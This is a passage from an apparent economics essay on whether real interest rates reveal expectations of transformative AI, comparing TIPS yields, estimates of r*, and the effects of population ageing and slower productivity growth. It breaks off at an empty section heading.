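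For rates to fall below their present level, AI would have to speed up the arrival of new products more than it speeds up spending. More plausibly, new products would offset part of the rise in rates. This offset could go unnoticed because official price indexes are slow to include new products and no statistic measures how quickly people tire of old ones.

Longer life might be the most valuable new product. In the replies to *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter thought AI would make extra money more valuable because it might extend people's lives. Another answered that this depends on the price of life extension and on how much more the second extra century costs than the first. If life extension is expensive, people have a strong reason to save for it. Even if it is cheap, they have more years to pay for, and a lower yearly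 risk of death makes them more willing to lend. Someone whose risk falls from 1.5% to 0.5% a year would accept an interest rate one percentage point lower.

### Lower inflation and lower policy rates

In US politics, the argument that AI lowers rates is mostly about the policy rate, the short-term nominal rate that the Federal Reserve controls. In *No, AI Doesn't Justify Lower Interest Rates*, Krugman attributes it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Fed chair Kevin Warsh, and Stephen Miran, whom President Trump appointed to the Fed's board. They argue that AI will raise productivity, which will reduce production costs and inflation, so the Fed can cut rates now. Krugman concedes that AI could reduce costs but rejects the conclusion.

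Christensen and Rudebusch report that Miran and Warsh think the Fed can hold real rates lower for some time without overheating the economy, because AI keeps expanding what the economy can produce. Christensen and Rudebusch take this to imply a lower r\*, but the claim about inflation and the claim about r\* can each be true without the other.

Suppose a central bank sets its policy rate by adding the natural rate (r\*), current inflation and half the amount by which inflation exceeds its 2% target. With r\* at 1% and inflation at 3%, the policy rate is 4.5%. If AI brings inflation down to 2%, the policy rate falls to 3%, though r\* is still 1%. If AI also raises r\* to 2.5%, as might follow from Fed governor Barr's argument about investment and saving, the policy rate goes back to 4.5%. Warsh could therefore be right that AI lowers inflation even if r\* rises.

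The Fed might also need to hold real rates below r\* for a while. If AI lets firms produce more before people raise their spending, prices weaken, and a temporarily low real rate encourages enough spending to buy the extra output. Because r\* excludes such temporary effects, AI would lower it only through something lasting, such as the extra saving in Maresca's and Caballero's models.

Even the temporary effect may not appear, depending on what people expect. Austan Goolsbee, president of the Chicago Fed, made this point in May, according to Axios' *Why an AI productivity boom could justify higher rates* (2026). In 1995, few people had recognised that a productivity boom was under way, so output could grow without much pressure on prices. By 1999 the boom was well known, and share prices already reflected it. Goolsbee argues that the Fed should be more open to raising rates in a year like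 1999, when people spend in anticipation of future gains.

Investment in AI can raise inflation in the same way. *Monetary Policy During Technological Transformation* (Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan, 2026) models firms that must train workers and reorganise before a new technology pays off. If the best available technology improves by 1%, firms raise this investment by about 7% and divert people and equipment from making goods. Measured productivity at first falls by 0.4%. Hours worked rise by 1.4%, workers earn and spend more, and inflation rises before the technology pays off. A central bank that responds firmly can reduce the rise in inflation by about 0.2 percentage points without slowing adoption much.

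They also report that although US output per hour has grown faster, productivity adjusted for the amount of capital and for how hard firms use their workers and machines has grown by only 1.16% a year since the start of 2023, close to its ten-year average of 1.11%. So the gains Warsh expects had barely begun to show in that measure. Blockworks reports that he expects AI investment to raise measured prices over the next year. In July he voted to keep the policy rate unchanged.

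These effects are hard to tell apart as they happen. Simone Lenzu, an economist at the New York Fed, argues that the spread of AI blurs the line between cyclical and structural changes. Bond markets can help somewhat. If investors expected AI only to reduce inflation, they would accept lower yields on ordinary Treasuries but have little reason to change what they pay for TIPS. A fall in long-dated TIPS yields would be better evidence that investors expected lower real rates.

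### The signs that each mechanism predicts

The table lists these mechanisms alongside those that raise real rates. Where an author gives no result for shares, the entry is the sign that the model's assumptions imply.

| Mechanism | Safe real yields | Share prices | Equity premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone expects to be much richer | Up | Unclear: higher profits but heavier discounting | Little change |
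| People fear extinction | Up | Down | Little change |
| Firms invest more to use AI | Up | Up | Unclear |
| Maresca, 2025: only capital gives a claim on AI wealth | Up, most at short maturities | Unclear | Down |
| Maresca, 2026: workers save in bonds | Slightly down | Unclear: faster growth but a higher required return | Up, from 6% to over 20% |
| Caballero: during the boom | Up | Up | Down, since returns disappoint |
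| Caballero: after a successful boom | Down | Ordinary valuations on much more capital | Little change |
| Chen: investors insure against displacement | Down | Up, most for AI shares | Down |
| New kinds of product | A smaller rise, or a fall | Higher than without new products | Little change |
| AI lowers inflation, as Warsh and Miran expect | Little lasting change, though nominal yields fall | Unclear | Unclear |

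Several of these effects could cancel each other out. Suppose γ is 4 and investors see a 1% yearly chance that AI brings either extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters, and a 0.46% yearly chance of Chen's singularity. The first chance raises the safe rate by about as much as the second lowers it. Yields would then be about the same as if investors had never thought about AI, even though they see about a one-in-seventy chance each year that it will overturn their lives.

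An economist who assumes that AI expectations must raise yields would conclude that these investors ignore AI. She would also read a fall in yields after an impressive AI release as a sign of fading expectations, when it might mean that workers and investors had become more worried about their incomes. Assuming that AI expectations must lower yields would lead to the opposite mistake. A test that assumes either sign cannot settle whether investors expect transformative AI, because its result depends on which of these models the economist chooses, and yields alone cannot show which is right.

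## Choosing which interest rate to measure

Every model of AI expectations makes a prediction about a real rate that no market quotes in pure form, so an economist testing one has to choose a published series, and the choice can change the result. Between the third quarter of 2018 and the first quarter of 2025, a long-run real rate taken from TIPS rose by 1.5 percentage points, while the median estimate of r\* from five macroeconomic models rose by only 0.3. Both figures come from *Are Financial Markets Good Predictors of R‑Star?* (2025), a post by Sophia Cho and John Williams on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog.

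### What a yield contains

Kim, Walsh and Wei (2019), in *Tips from TIPS*, set out the accounting in three lines:

- nominal yield = real yield + expected inflation + inflation risk premium
- real yield = average expected real short rate + real term premium
- TIPS yield = real yield + liquidity premium

The inflation risk premium compensates holders of ordinary bonds for the risk of unexpected inflation. The real term premium compensates bondholders for the risk that real rates will rise after they buy. The liquidity premium compensates TIPS holders for owning a bond that is harder to sell than an ordinary Treasury.

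The ten-year TIPS yield was close to 2.9% in early December 2026. Nobody observes its components, so this split is only an illustration. If investors expect the real short rate to average 1.0% over the first five years and 1.8% over the next five, the ten-year average is 1.4%. With a liquidity premium of 0.3 percentage points, the term premium must be 1.2 points.

If investors come to believe that AI will raise short rates by one point from the sixth year on, the average expected rate rises to 1.9% and the yield to 3.4%. But the yield would also reach 3.4% if worries about government deficits raised the term premium to 1.7 points, or if a market panic raised the liquidity premium to 0.8.

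### Nominal yields and TIPS

Before 1997 the United States had no TIPS, so for earlier years an economist has to estimate the real rate by subtracting forecasters' expected inflation from an ordinary Treasury yield. The result still includes the inflation risk premium and the term premium. It is also lowered by the convenience yield, the return investors give up to hold something so safe and easy to sell. Kim and colleagues describe an inflation risk premium that was probably sizeable in the 1970s and 1980s, when investors feared high inflation combined with weak growth, and that later became low or even negative. If that premium fell from one percentage point to zero, this measure would show a one-point fall in the real rate even though the real rate had not changed.

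The choice between nominal and inflation-linked bonds matters much less for the recent rise in yields. The investment firm DoubleLine calculates in *The Parallel Rise in Real and Nominal Yields* that the thirty-year nominal yield had risen by 114 basis points since the end of 2023 and the thirty-year real yield by 107.

Economists disagree about how much the liquidity premium has distorted the trend in TIPS yields. In Kim and colleagues' model, the premium on ten-year TIPS was about one point until 2003, fell to roughly zero by 2005 and spiked in the 2008–09 financial crisis, according to the data page for their Federal Reserve note, *Tips from TIPS* (2019). By that estimate, about a point of the record 4.41% yield of January 2000 compensated investors for holding an unfamiliar bond. If the premium is still near zero, removing it from both yields leaves today's only about half a point below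 the 2000 peak, instead of 1.5 points. Christensen and Rudebusch (2019), in *A New Normal for Interest Rates?*, estimate an average premium of 0.34 points that stayed fairly steady outside the crisis, which would explain little of the long fall in yields.

The liquidity premium also tends to rise in times of stress, when investors rush into ordinary Treasuries. Kim and colleagues compared weekly changes in the premium with changes in the extra yield on risky corporate bonds. The correlation was 0.27 over the whole period since 1999, and 0.48 in weeks when a common measure of expected stock volatility moved sharply. When investors sold AI shares in November 2026, TIPS yields rose and the breakeven rate fell. A higher liquidity premium may explain part of both moves.

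TIPS are indexed to the consumer price index, which tends to rise slightly faster than the index the Fed targets, so TIPS holders gain a little more purchasing power than the quoted yield implies. Christensen and Rudebusch (2017), in *New Evidence for a Lower New Normal in Interest Rates*, add 0.23 percentage points to their TIPS-based estimate of r\* to correct for this. If the gap between the indexes is constant, the correction changes the level of the real rate but not its trend.

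### Rates for the more distant future

The five-year forward rate starting in five years is the return that today's prices imply for years six to ten. A ten-year yield is roughly the average of the rates for its two five-year halves, so the forward rate is about twice the ten-year yield minus the five-year yield. If five-year TIPS yield 2.4% and ten-year TIPS yield 2.9%, the forward rate is about 3.4%. It leaves out the years in which the Fed's current policy has most of its effect. But because the calculation doubles the ten-year yield, a liquidity premium that adds 0.1 points to that yield and nothing to the five-year yield adds 0.2 points to the forward rate. Christensen and Rudebusch regard the forward rate as only a first approximation to r\*, because it includes term and liquidity premiums that change over time.

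The ten-year yield may not reflect expectations about AI's effects decades from now. Suppose investors see a 20% chance that AI makes bonds worthless between ten and thirty years from now, and no chance that it does so sooner. The ten-year yield and the rate for years six to ten would not move. The thirty-year yield would rise by 0.74 percentage points, and the rate for years eleven to thirty would rise by 1.1 percentage points.

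Published yields are enough to calculate that twenty-year rate. The thirty-year TIPS yield was 3.05% in mid-July 2026, and the Treasury sold ten-year TIPS at 2.50% at the end of the month, according to Real Investment Advice's *Three Percent Real TIPS Yields Boring But Valuable* (2026). Subtracting ten years at 2.50% from thirty years at 3.05% leaves about 3.3% a year for the final twenty years.

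The thirty-year yield has two drawbacks. Its history is short, because the Treasury stopped selling thirty-year TIPS in 2001 and resumed only in 2010, and the few that traded in between had erratic prices. It also contains a term premium that is hard to measure, since surveys and models of r\* mostly extend no more than ten years ahead.

### Four ways to estimate r\*

By definition, r\* contains no term or liquidity premium. The estimates discussed here mostly refer to the real short rate expected five to ten years ahead.

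The best-known method, by Thomas Laubach and John Williams, infers r\* from output and inflation. Suppose the real short rate has been 1% for two years, output has been above its sustainable level and inflation has risen. In their model, this means policy was stimulating the economy, so r\* was probably above 1%. If the Fed raises the real rate to 2% and growth slows only to its normal pace, the estimate settles near 2%. A statistical procedure called a Kalman filter updates the estimate with each quarter's data and allows for the possibility that a temporary shock caused the boom.

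Those shocks are the main difficulty. In Eberly, Edelberg and colleagues' *Is the neutral rate of interest going to start climbing* (2025), the economist Lukasz Rachel explains that they are so hard to separate from the effect of interest rates that the estimates have wide error bands. The Mercatus Center's *Survey Measures of the Natural Rate of Interest* reports that the standard errors can reach several percentage points. Other economists have objected that output responds only weakly to real rates in the data, which removes much of the evidence the method needs. Beliefs about AI in the 2040s also can't affect this estimate unless they have already changed what people spend or firms invest.

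Marco Del Negro and his co-authors instead treat the slow movement in real rates shared by eighteen rich countries as global r\*, which they estimate from short- and long-term interest rates and inflation. Liberty Street Economics' *The Post‑Pandemic Global R\** (2026) put it at 0.31% for the world and 0.46% for the United States in 2024. The 95% band runs from about −1.5% to above 2%, and even the 68% band from about −0.5% to above 1%.

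Changes are easier to estimate than levels, probably because subtracting one year from another removes any error that affects every year equally. Del Negro and colleagues estimate that from 2019 to 2024, r\* rose by 1.11 percentage points in the US (95% band 0.18 to 2.06) and by 0.79 points globally (0.07 to 1.49). A rise in so many countries at once makes purely American explanations less convincing. Del Negro and colleagues attribute part of the rise to a lower convenience yield.

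Surveys are the simplest method. Twice a year the Blue Chip survey asks professional forecasters for their long-range predictions, and subtracting their expected inflation from their expected policy rate gives a measure of r\*. Economists do the same with the longer-run projections that Fed officials publish. Bond premiums cannot distort these answers, but forecasters don't set bond prices, and they might dismiss AI scenarios that investors take seriously, or the reverse.

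### The daily bond-price models

The fourth method estimates r\* from bond prices for every trading day. Its model summarises the yields on bonds of all maturities by a few factors, such as their general level and the gap between long and short yields. The model then forecasts short rates from the past behaviour of these factors. It also assumes that no trader can make a riskless profit by combining bonds of different maturities, which ties their prices together. Apart from small fitting errors, any part of a long yield that the forecast short rates do not explain is a premium. The estimate of r\* is the average short rate forecast for years six to ten.

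Christensen and Rudebusch compare four such models:

| Model | Data | Premiums removed | Date of lowest r\* | Rise from then to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christensen, Lopez and Rudebusch | Nominal and TIPS yields | Term | August 2020 | 0.96 points |
| D'Amico, Kim and Wei | Nominal and TIPS yields, inflation, surveys | Term and liquidity | August 2020 | 1.47 points |
| TIPS-only | TIPS prices | Term | November 2021 | 1.23 points |
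| TIPS-only with liquidity | TIPS prices | Term and liquidity | May 2021 | 1.00 point |

The average rise in r\* is 1.16 percentage points. The gap between the highest and lowest of the four estimates of its level has stayed at about one point, nearly as large as the rise.

The first two models have to describe how inflation behaves, and a mistake there can distort the estimate of the real rate, which is a serious risk after the price shocks of the early 2020s. The TIPS-only models avoid this problem, but their data begin only in the late 1990s. The fourth model uses each bond's age to estimate the liquidity premium. As a bond gets older, more of it ends up with investors who never sell, so price differences between older and newer TIPS show the extra yield buyers demand for illiquidity. In the 2019 paper, this feature raised the number of estimated parameters from 17 to 151.

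All four depend on how quickly short rates tend to return to normal, and a few decades of data contain too few swings to estimate that speed precisely. For the simpler TIPS-only model, Christensen and Rudebusch estimated in 2019 that the error in r\* had a standard deviation of about one percentage point. Some models go badly wrong, such as a rival they examined that put r\* below zero for almost the whole period since the late 1990s.

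Christensen and Mouabbi (2025), in *A Rising Star*, apply a similar method to the euro area, using French government bonds linked to euro-area inflation. They estimate that r\* fell from above 1.5% in 2002 to below −1.5% at the end of 2021 and had regained about half the loss by March 2025.

These models estimate r\* as investors perceive it, and investors may be wrong. Liberty Street Economics' *A Window into Bond Investors' Uncertainty About R‑Star* (2026) examines how precisely they know it. A central banker trying to set policy correctly has reason to worry about investors' errors, but an economist studying AI expectations wants to measure their beliefs whether or not they are correct.

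### How the choice of model changes the trend

Cho and Williams compare many estimates at the same two dates. The table adds the premium that each bond-price model implies, calculated by subtracting r\* from the five-year TIPS rate starting in five years.

| Measure | 2018, third quarter | 2025, first quarter | Change | Change in implied premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIPS rate | 0.9% | 2.4% | +1.5 | |
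| Ajello, Benzoni and Chyruk | −0.1% | 1.7% | +1.8 | −0.3 |
| TIPS-only | 0.7% | 1.3% | +0.6 | +0.9 |
| D'Amico, Kim and Wei | 0.8% | 1.3% | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| Christensen, Lopez and Rudebusch | 1.6% | 1.5% | −0.1 | +1.6 |

In the model of Ajello, Benzoni and Chyruk, which estimates r\* from nominal Treasury yields and inflation data, expected real rates rise by 1.8 points, and AI might explain some or all of that rise. In the last model in the table, only the premium rises, so there is no increase in expected real rates to explain.

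The size of the measured rise depends as much on the starting date as on the model. D'Amico, Kim and Wei's estimate rose by 1.47 percentage points from its low in August 2020 but by only about half a point from 2018. Roughly two-thirds of the rise since 2020 was therefore a recovery from a pandemic slump, which need not have involved AI expectations. Cho and Williams conclude from the full set of models that r\* was between a quarter and half a point above its 2018 level.

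Estimates of the trend also change with hindsight. In Cho and Williams's comparison, Del Negro's method gives a fall in US r\* of 0.2 points since 2018, while Del Negro and colleagues' own later estimate is a rise of 1.1 points since 2019. Much of the difference probably arises because the first comparison uses the estimate an economist would have made in 2018, before the very low rates of the pandemic, whereas the second revises the past using later data. Another Liberty Street Economics post warns against treating real-time and retrospective estimates as equivalent. Estimates from bond prices are less prone to revision because past prices don't change, but they still shift when the models' parameters are re-estimated. For 2012 to 2016, the TIPS-only model's real-time estimates were on average 0.35 points higher than those made with data to the end of 2016.

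Economists also disagree about how much of the recent rise in yields is a premium. In *Why have far-forward nominal Treasury rates increased so much*, Covitz and Engstrom (2026) take the nominal rate for the year between nine and ten years ahead and subtract expected inflation, the inflation risk premium and the expected real short rate. The remainder, the real risk premium, has risen by about two percentage points in recent years, which they attribute to fears of supply shocks and unsustainable federal debt. By contrast, Christensen and Mouabbi attribute about three-quarters of the rise in euro-area real yields since 2021 to r\*. Econbrowser's *The Change in 10 Year Yields* (2026) attributes 15 basis points of the 22-basis-point rise in the ten-year TIPS yield between 27 February and 30 April 2026 to higher expected real rates.

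Covitz and Engstrom's subtraction could hide an AI effect. They measure the expected real short rate as the median of a Laubach–Williams-type estimate, the Blue Chip survey and a statistical trend. If bond investors expected AI to raise rates in ten years and forecasters did not, the difference would be counted as part of the risk premium. Their result therefore cannot rule out AI expectations, but it isn't evidence for them either.

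### How well market measures predict real rates

A market rate that measures r\* well should help predict where real short rates eventually settle. Cho and Williams tested this by relating the Fed's real policy rate to each measure's value three years earlier. The TIPS rate for years six to ten had essentially no predictive power, and it did no better with a lag of four or five years.

D'Amico, Kim and Wei's bond-price model, which removes the premiums, did better, explaining 13% of the variation in real rates three years later. The macroeconomic estimate by Holston, Laubach and Williams, from a later version of Laubach and Williams's model, explained 16%. The Blue Chip survey explained 5% over a smaller set of dates. Adding the bond-price model or the survey to the macroeconomic estimate did not improve the forecasts. Cho and Williams conclude that economists should look to macroeconomic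 models first.

None of the measures predicted well. Even the best forecasts had a typical error of 1.9 percentage points, larger than the whole rise in r\* since 2020. The main test used 106 quarters of data, which contain only about nine separate three-year spans, so the difference between 13% and 16% means little. Williams helped to create the model that did best, although he and Cho gave it only the data available at the time.

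The test is a stronger argument against using raw TIPS yields to measure r\* than against using them to measure beliefs about AI. Investors could be right to expect an AI boom in the 2040s even if their bond prices failed to predict the policy rate three years later. But if the yields fail the test because their premiums swing for other reasons, which Cho and Williams think is plausible, those swings will also obscure beliefs about AI.

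### Rules for choosing a series

Each series suits a different job:

| Series | Best use | Mistake it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal yield minus surveyed inflation | Years before TIPS existed | Taking a lower inflation risk premium for a lower real rate |
| Ten-year TIPS yield | AI expected within a decade | Taking market stress for AI optimism |
| Five-year rate starting in five years | Leaving out the Fed's current policy | Treating it as r\* |
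| Thirty-year TIPS yield | AI expected decades ahead | Taking worries about deficits for AI expectations |
| Surveys of r\* | A check that bond premiums cannot distort | Assuming that forecasters and investors agree |
| Macroeconomic r\* | Slow forces such as ageing | Comparing a real-time estimate with a retrospective one |
| Daily r\* from bond prices | Reactions to news | Trusting the level from a single model |

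The thirty-year TIPS yield is the best starting point for measuring an AI signal decades ahead, but subtracting an estimated term premium from it could remove part of that signal. Suppose again that γ is 2 and investors see a 20% chance that growth jumps from 2% to 30% after fifteen years. In the standard formula the short rate would then jump from 5% to 61%, which raises the average expected short rate over thirty years by 5.6 points. But the thirty-year yield rises by only 0.74 points, so by the accounting identity the term premium must have fallen by almost five points. Data since the 1980s contain no such jump in rates, so a model fitted to them would divide the 0.74 points between r\* and the premium according to patterns from calmer times.

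The daily r\* estimates are more useful for a moderate boom that investors expect within ten years. An economist should then use all four models, since a result that holds in only one may come from that model's assumptions. She should also choose the starting date before looking at the results, and report the change since 2018 or 2019 as well as the change since the low of 2020–21.

Studies of ageing and slower growth usually estimate their effects on r\*, so a researcher should subtract those effects from an estimate of r\*. If she subtracts them from a TIPS yield, the residual will include any change in the term and liquidity premiums. For example, if ageing and slower growth had raised r\* by half a percentage point between 2018 and 2025, subtracting that from the rise in the TIPS yield would have left a full point unexplained. By D'Amico, Kim and Wei's estimate, that whole point came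 from a higher premium.

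## Population ageing and slower growth

In 1960 the typical rich country had 16 people over 65 for every 100 of working age. By 2020 it had 30. Economists broadly agree that this ageing has lowered real interest rates, but their estimates of its effect between 1970 and 2015 range from less than one percentage point to more than three. Productivity growth has also slowed, which should lower rates. An expected AI boom should raise them through the same mechanism, so slower growth is much harder than ageing to separate from AI expectations.

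### How ageing affects saving and investment

*Demographics and Real Interest Rates* (Carvalho and Ferrero, 2016) describes three ways ageing can change the real rate. The simplest is that people who expect a longer retirement save more for it. If a man works for 45 years, earns no interest and wants to spend the same amount every year, his saving depends on how long he expects to be retired. If he expects 15 years of retirement, he has to spread 45 years of pay over 60 years, so he saves 25% of it. If he expects 20 years, he saves 31%. Life expectancy at 65 in rich countries rose by a similar number of years between 1960 and 2020, from 14 to 20.

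Some evidence shows that people respond this way. Chow and colleagues cite a study of Malawi in which people saved more, and spent more on schooling, once a new AIDS treatment had lengthened their expected lives. In an experiment there, people who had been too pessimistic about their survival invested more in crops and livestock after researchers told them they would probably live longer. In the United States, people who expect to die early save less, even after allowing for income and attitude to risk. These studies compare individuals, so they support the reasoning but don't measure the effect on a country's interest rate.

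Slower population growth also reduces the need for new capital. If the workforce grows by 1% a year, firms must add 1% more machines each year to keep the number per worker the same. If the workforce stops growing but people save as before, each worker gets more machines and each extra machine earns less. Firms will then borrow those savings only at a lower interest rate.

The third effect instead pushes the real rate up by lowering total saving. A smaller workforce eventually means more retirees per worker, and retirees spend more of their wealth each year than workers do.

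All of this assumes that people plan mainly for their own lifetimes. In the simplest models, a family behaves like one person who lives forever, and its members' ages may have no effect on the real rate. Economists who study ageing therefore use overlapping-generations models, in which people of different ages differ in their earnings, savings and remaining years of life.

### Four estimates of the effect

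Gagnon, Johannsen and López-Salido (2016), in *Understanding the New Normal*, built a detailed model of this kind for the United States. It uses actual and projected death rates, births, employment rates and migration from 1900 onwards. Adults in the model know how these will change when they choose how much to save. The main version has no productivity growth, so only demographic changes can move the interest rate.

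In the model, the real rate rises during the 1960s and 1970s as the baby boomers, born between the end of the Second World War and the mid-1960s, start work and make capital scarce. It peaks around 1980 and then falls by 1¼ percentage points, most steeply shortly after 2000. Lower birth rates and higher employment each account for about half a point of the fall, and longer lives account for the rest. The benchmark, a statistical estimate of the long-run real rate, fell by only three-quarters of a point, so by that measure ageing explains more than the whole fall.

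With births, deaths and employment rates held at their 1960 levels, the real rate in the model did not fall after 1980. It fell almost as much as in the main version when they were held at their 1980 levels instead. The demographic changes that mattered most had therefore already happened by 1980, and the fall was largely predictable.

The published version, Gagnon, Johannsen and López-Salido (2021), puts the fall since the 1980s at a little more than one percentage point. One weakness of their model is that people in it don't deliberately leave money to their children. Sajedi (2017), in a conference discussion with the same title, also questioned how well the model reproduces saving over a lifetime and whether it captures the permanent rise in life expectancy.

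In the model of Carvalho, Ferrero and colleagues (2025), in *Demographics and Real Interest Rates Across Countries and Over Time*, longer lives lower real rates far more than slower workforce growth does. The model has a small young country, a small old one and the rest of the world, and investors pay a cost to hold foreign assets. Its world real rate falls from 4.94% in 1990 to 2.83% in 2019, about a third of the actual fall. Most of the modelled decline disappears if life expectancy stays at its 1990 level. Holding workforce growth constant changes little, because slower growth means both more capital per worker, which lowers the rate, and more retirees who spend, which raises it, and the two effects nearly cancel out.

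In their own regressions, however, which cover 19 rich countries from 1979 to 2019, slower workforce growth lowered real rates by more than longer lives did. They suggest this may be because people do not fully realise how much longer they will live. Longer lives appear to raise real rates unless the regressions include government debt and pension spending. Ageing countries spend more on pensions, which raises real rates and can hide the effect of longer lives. With both included, each country's own demographic changes lowered its real rate by 1 to 1.5 percentage points on average.

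The largest estimate, more than three percentage points between 1970 and 2015, comes from a 2019 paper by Eggertsson, Mehrotra and Robbins. Gagnon and colleagues' published model gives less than one point for the same years, partly because the rate in their model was still rising in the 1970s. *Demographics, Wealth, and Global Imbalances in the Twenty-First Century* (Auclert, Malmberg and colleagues, 2021) traces much of the disagreement to how much more wealth an older population holds in each model, which can be checked against household surveys. The increase in wealth is about right in Gagnon and colleagues' model but about three times too large in Eggertsson and colleagues' model, which is a good reason to discount the three-point estimate.

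### Measuring the effect from wealth by age

A hypothetical small town illustrates Auclert and colleagues' method. It has 80 workers, each with $200,000 in savings and a $60,000 salary, and 20 retirees, each with $400,000 in savings. The town's wealth is $24 million, five times its yearly earnings of $4.8 million. If the town ages until it has 70 workers and 30 retirees, with the same savings and salaries per person, its wealth rises to $26 million and its earnings fall to $4.2 million. The change in age mix alone raises the ratio of wealth to earnings by 24%, to 6.2.

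The calculation covers 25 countries and uses household surveys from around 2016 and United Nations population projections. If interest rates did not change, ageing would raise the wealth people want to hold, relative to GDP, by an average of 32% by 2100. The rate of return must then fall until asset demand and supply match. In the central case, each one-percentage-point fall in the return reduces the wealth people want to hold by 18% and increases the capital firms use by 8%, closing about 26 points of the 32-point gap. The return therefore falls by 32/26, or 1.23 percentage points.

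Auclert, Malmberg and colleagues (2024) reduced this estimate to 1.07 points in a presentation of the same work that used newer data. Plausible assumptions about how readily people shift spending over time and how easily firms replace workers with machines give results from 0.6 to 2.5 points. The same method attributes about half of the fall in returns between 1950 and 2016 to ageing.

These calculations use the average return on all wealth, including shares and housing, but economists looking for AI expectations usually study the return on safe bonds. Safe rates have fallen sharply since the 1980s, and older people may prefer safe assets, so if ageing explains half of the fall in the average return, it may not explain half of the fall in bond yields. Auclert and colleagues tried a version in which the proportion of wealth held in risky assets varies with age, and the average return fell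 by about the same amount.

### Whether ageing will push rates back up

Goodhart and Pradhan argue in their 2020 book *The Great Demographic Reversal* that ageing will soon raise interest rates. Baby boomers saved while they worked, but once retired they spend their savings without producing anything. Firms that cannot find enough workers will also invest in machines instead. If saving falls faster than investment, real rates rise. In 2023 the economist Larry Summers similarly predicted a shift to "less saving because aging has happened".

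One reply is that most retirees do not run down their wealth very far. Some keep it in case they live to a great age or need expensive care, and others to leave it to their children. In Auclert and colleagues' projections for the United States, ageing raises wealth relative to GDP throughout the century, though more slowly towards 2100.

"Demographics, Wealth, and Global Imbalances in the Twenty-First Century" accepts that ageing will reduce saving as a share of GDP, by between 0.1 and 8.9 percentage points across the 25 countries it studies. It argues that this does not imply higher rates, because slower growth reduces the need for saving even more. In an economy that grows steadily, the ratio of wealth to GDP equals the saving rate divided by the growth rate. A country that saves 10% of its GDP and grows by 2% a year has wealth of five times GDP. If ageing cuts saving to 7.5% and growth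 to 1.25%, people want to hold wealth of six times GDP. But firms and the government still need funds worth only five times GDP, and maintaining that ratio now takes only 6.25% of GDP a year. Savers offer 7.5%, so the real rate has to fall.

This is a strong answer to the claim that retirees' spending will raise rates, but a weaker one to the claim about machines. In Auclert and colleagues' model, firms use more capital per worker only because borrowing has become cheaper, which rules out a wave of automation caused by labour shortages. They cite a model by Moll and co-authors in which automation raises real rates. If employers in ageing countries buy AI systems because they cannot hire, the higher investment would be an effect of both ageing and AI, and there would be no clearly right way to divide it between them.

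Government borrowing to meet the cost of ageing could also reverse the effect. If governments relied entirely on higher taxes instead, the return would fall by 0.96 points by 2100 in Auclert and colleagues' fuller model. If they cut benefits, people would have to save more for themselves and it would fall by 1.49 points. Auclert, Malmberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Race Between Asset Supply and Asset Demand*, estimate that ageing will add 220% of GDP to the demand for US assets by 2100, but that on current policy the cost of pensions and health care would add nearly 500% of GDP to government debt. Ageing would then eventually raise US real rates, though not for the reason Goodhart and Pradhan give.

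### Slower productivity growth

In the standard formula, a productivity slowdown lowers the real rate and an AI boom raises it, both through the same growth term. If productivity growth slows by half a percentage point, the real rate falls by a quarter of a point when γ is 0.5 and by a full point when γ is 2.

Slower growth can also lower rates without changing anyone's expectations. If pay rises with productivity at 2% a year, a worker today earns 81% more than a worker of the same age did thirty years ago, compared with 35% more at 1% a year. With the slower growth, older people's savings from past wages are about a third larger relative to today's wages. Auclert and colleagues use this reasoning in their 2025 paper, where slower productivity growth is one of the forces that raised the demand for US assets after 1950.

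This second mechanism operates only after growth has changed, so we can learn little from it about an AI boom that people only expect. Slow growth and low rates could have been linked in the past even if nobody ever adjusted their saving to a forecast.

The effect of the slowdown also depends on the period studied. When Gagnon and colleagues added actual productivity growth to their model, the total fall in the real rate since 1980 hardly changed. But the fall was more abrupt, because productivity grew quickly during the information technology boom of the late 1990s and early 2000s and then slowed. Slower growth will therefore account for more of the fall in a study that starts in 2000 than in one that starts in 1980.

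### Whether growth moves real rates at all

Several long historical studies cast doubt on the link. Hamilton and co-authors (2016) found little sign that permanent forces caused the fall in real rates, and pointed instead to temporary ones such as debt repayment and tighter financial regulation. Borio and co-authors (first circulated in 2017) found in about 150 years of data that none of the usual influences on saving and investment explained real rates. Lunsford and West (2019), using more than a century of US data, found that demographic changes explained some of the movement but that the link with growth was weak or negative. Rogoff and co-authors (2024) used data going back to the fourteenth century and found no relationship between long-term real rates and output or population growth.

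Carvalho and colleagues' regressions give a similar result for recent decades. They measure the real rate as a short-term interest rate minus a forecast of the next year's inflation. When they add only productivity growth to the demographic variables, an extra point of productivity growth is associated with a real rate up to 0.52 points higher, but the estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. When they also include government debt and pension spending, the estimate is zero. In their theoretical model, however, an extra 0.1 points of productivity growth raised a small country's real rate by 0.17 points in 1990, or 1.7 points for each point of productivity growth.

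Chow and colleagues find a positive link between forecast growth and ten-year real interest rates. They collected professional forecasts of growth and inflation over the next ten years for 89 countries, covering about three decades. They measured the real rate in two ways, using either inflation-linked bonds from 14 countries or the yield on ordinary ten-year government bonds minus forecast inflation. They also subtracted an estimate of the risk of government default from both measures.

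The table shows the percentage-point rise in the real rate associated with a one-point rise in expected growth. Each cell covers the results for both GDP and consumption.

| What they compared | Inflation-linked bonds | Ordinary bonds minus forecast inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Levels of rates and expected growth | 0.60 to 0.65 | 0.19 |
| Changes from one survey to the next | 0.50 to 0.99 | 0.23 to 0.42 |
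| Changes over two years | 0.41 to 0.44 | 0.28 to 0.33 |
| Changes over five years | 0.40 to 0.63 | 0.82 to 0.89 |

The average slope is 0.53, and nearly all the estimates are clearly different from zero. Chow and colleagues prefer the results for changes because errors in estimating default risk distort the levels. But expected growth explains at most 10% of the variation in any of the comparisons of changes. If the slope measures γ, then γ is at the bottom of the usual range. At that value, a one-in-five chance of 5% growth adds only about 14 basis points to the thirty-year real rate.

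In data from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, they again find that higher real rates were followed by faster growth over the next ten to twenty years. Their fitted line implies that the US ten-year real rate of 1.6% at the end of 2022 corresponds to average growth of 2.6% over the following decade. However, US data on these bonds begin in 1999 and so cover only about two separate decades.

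### Why the results differ

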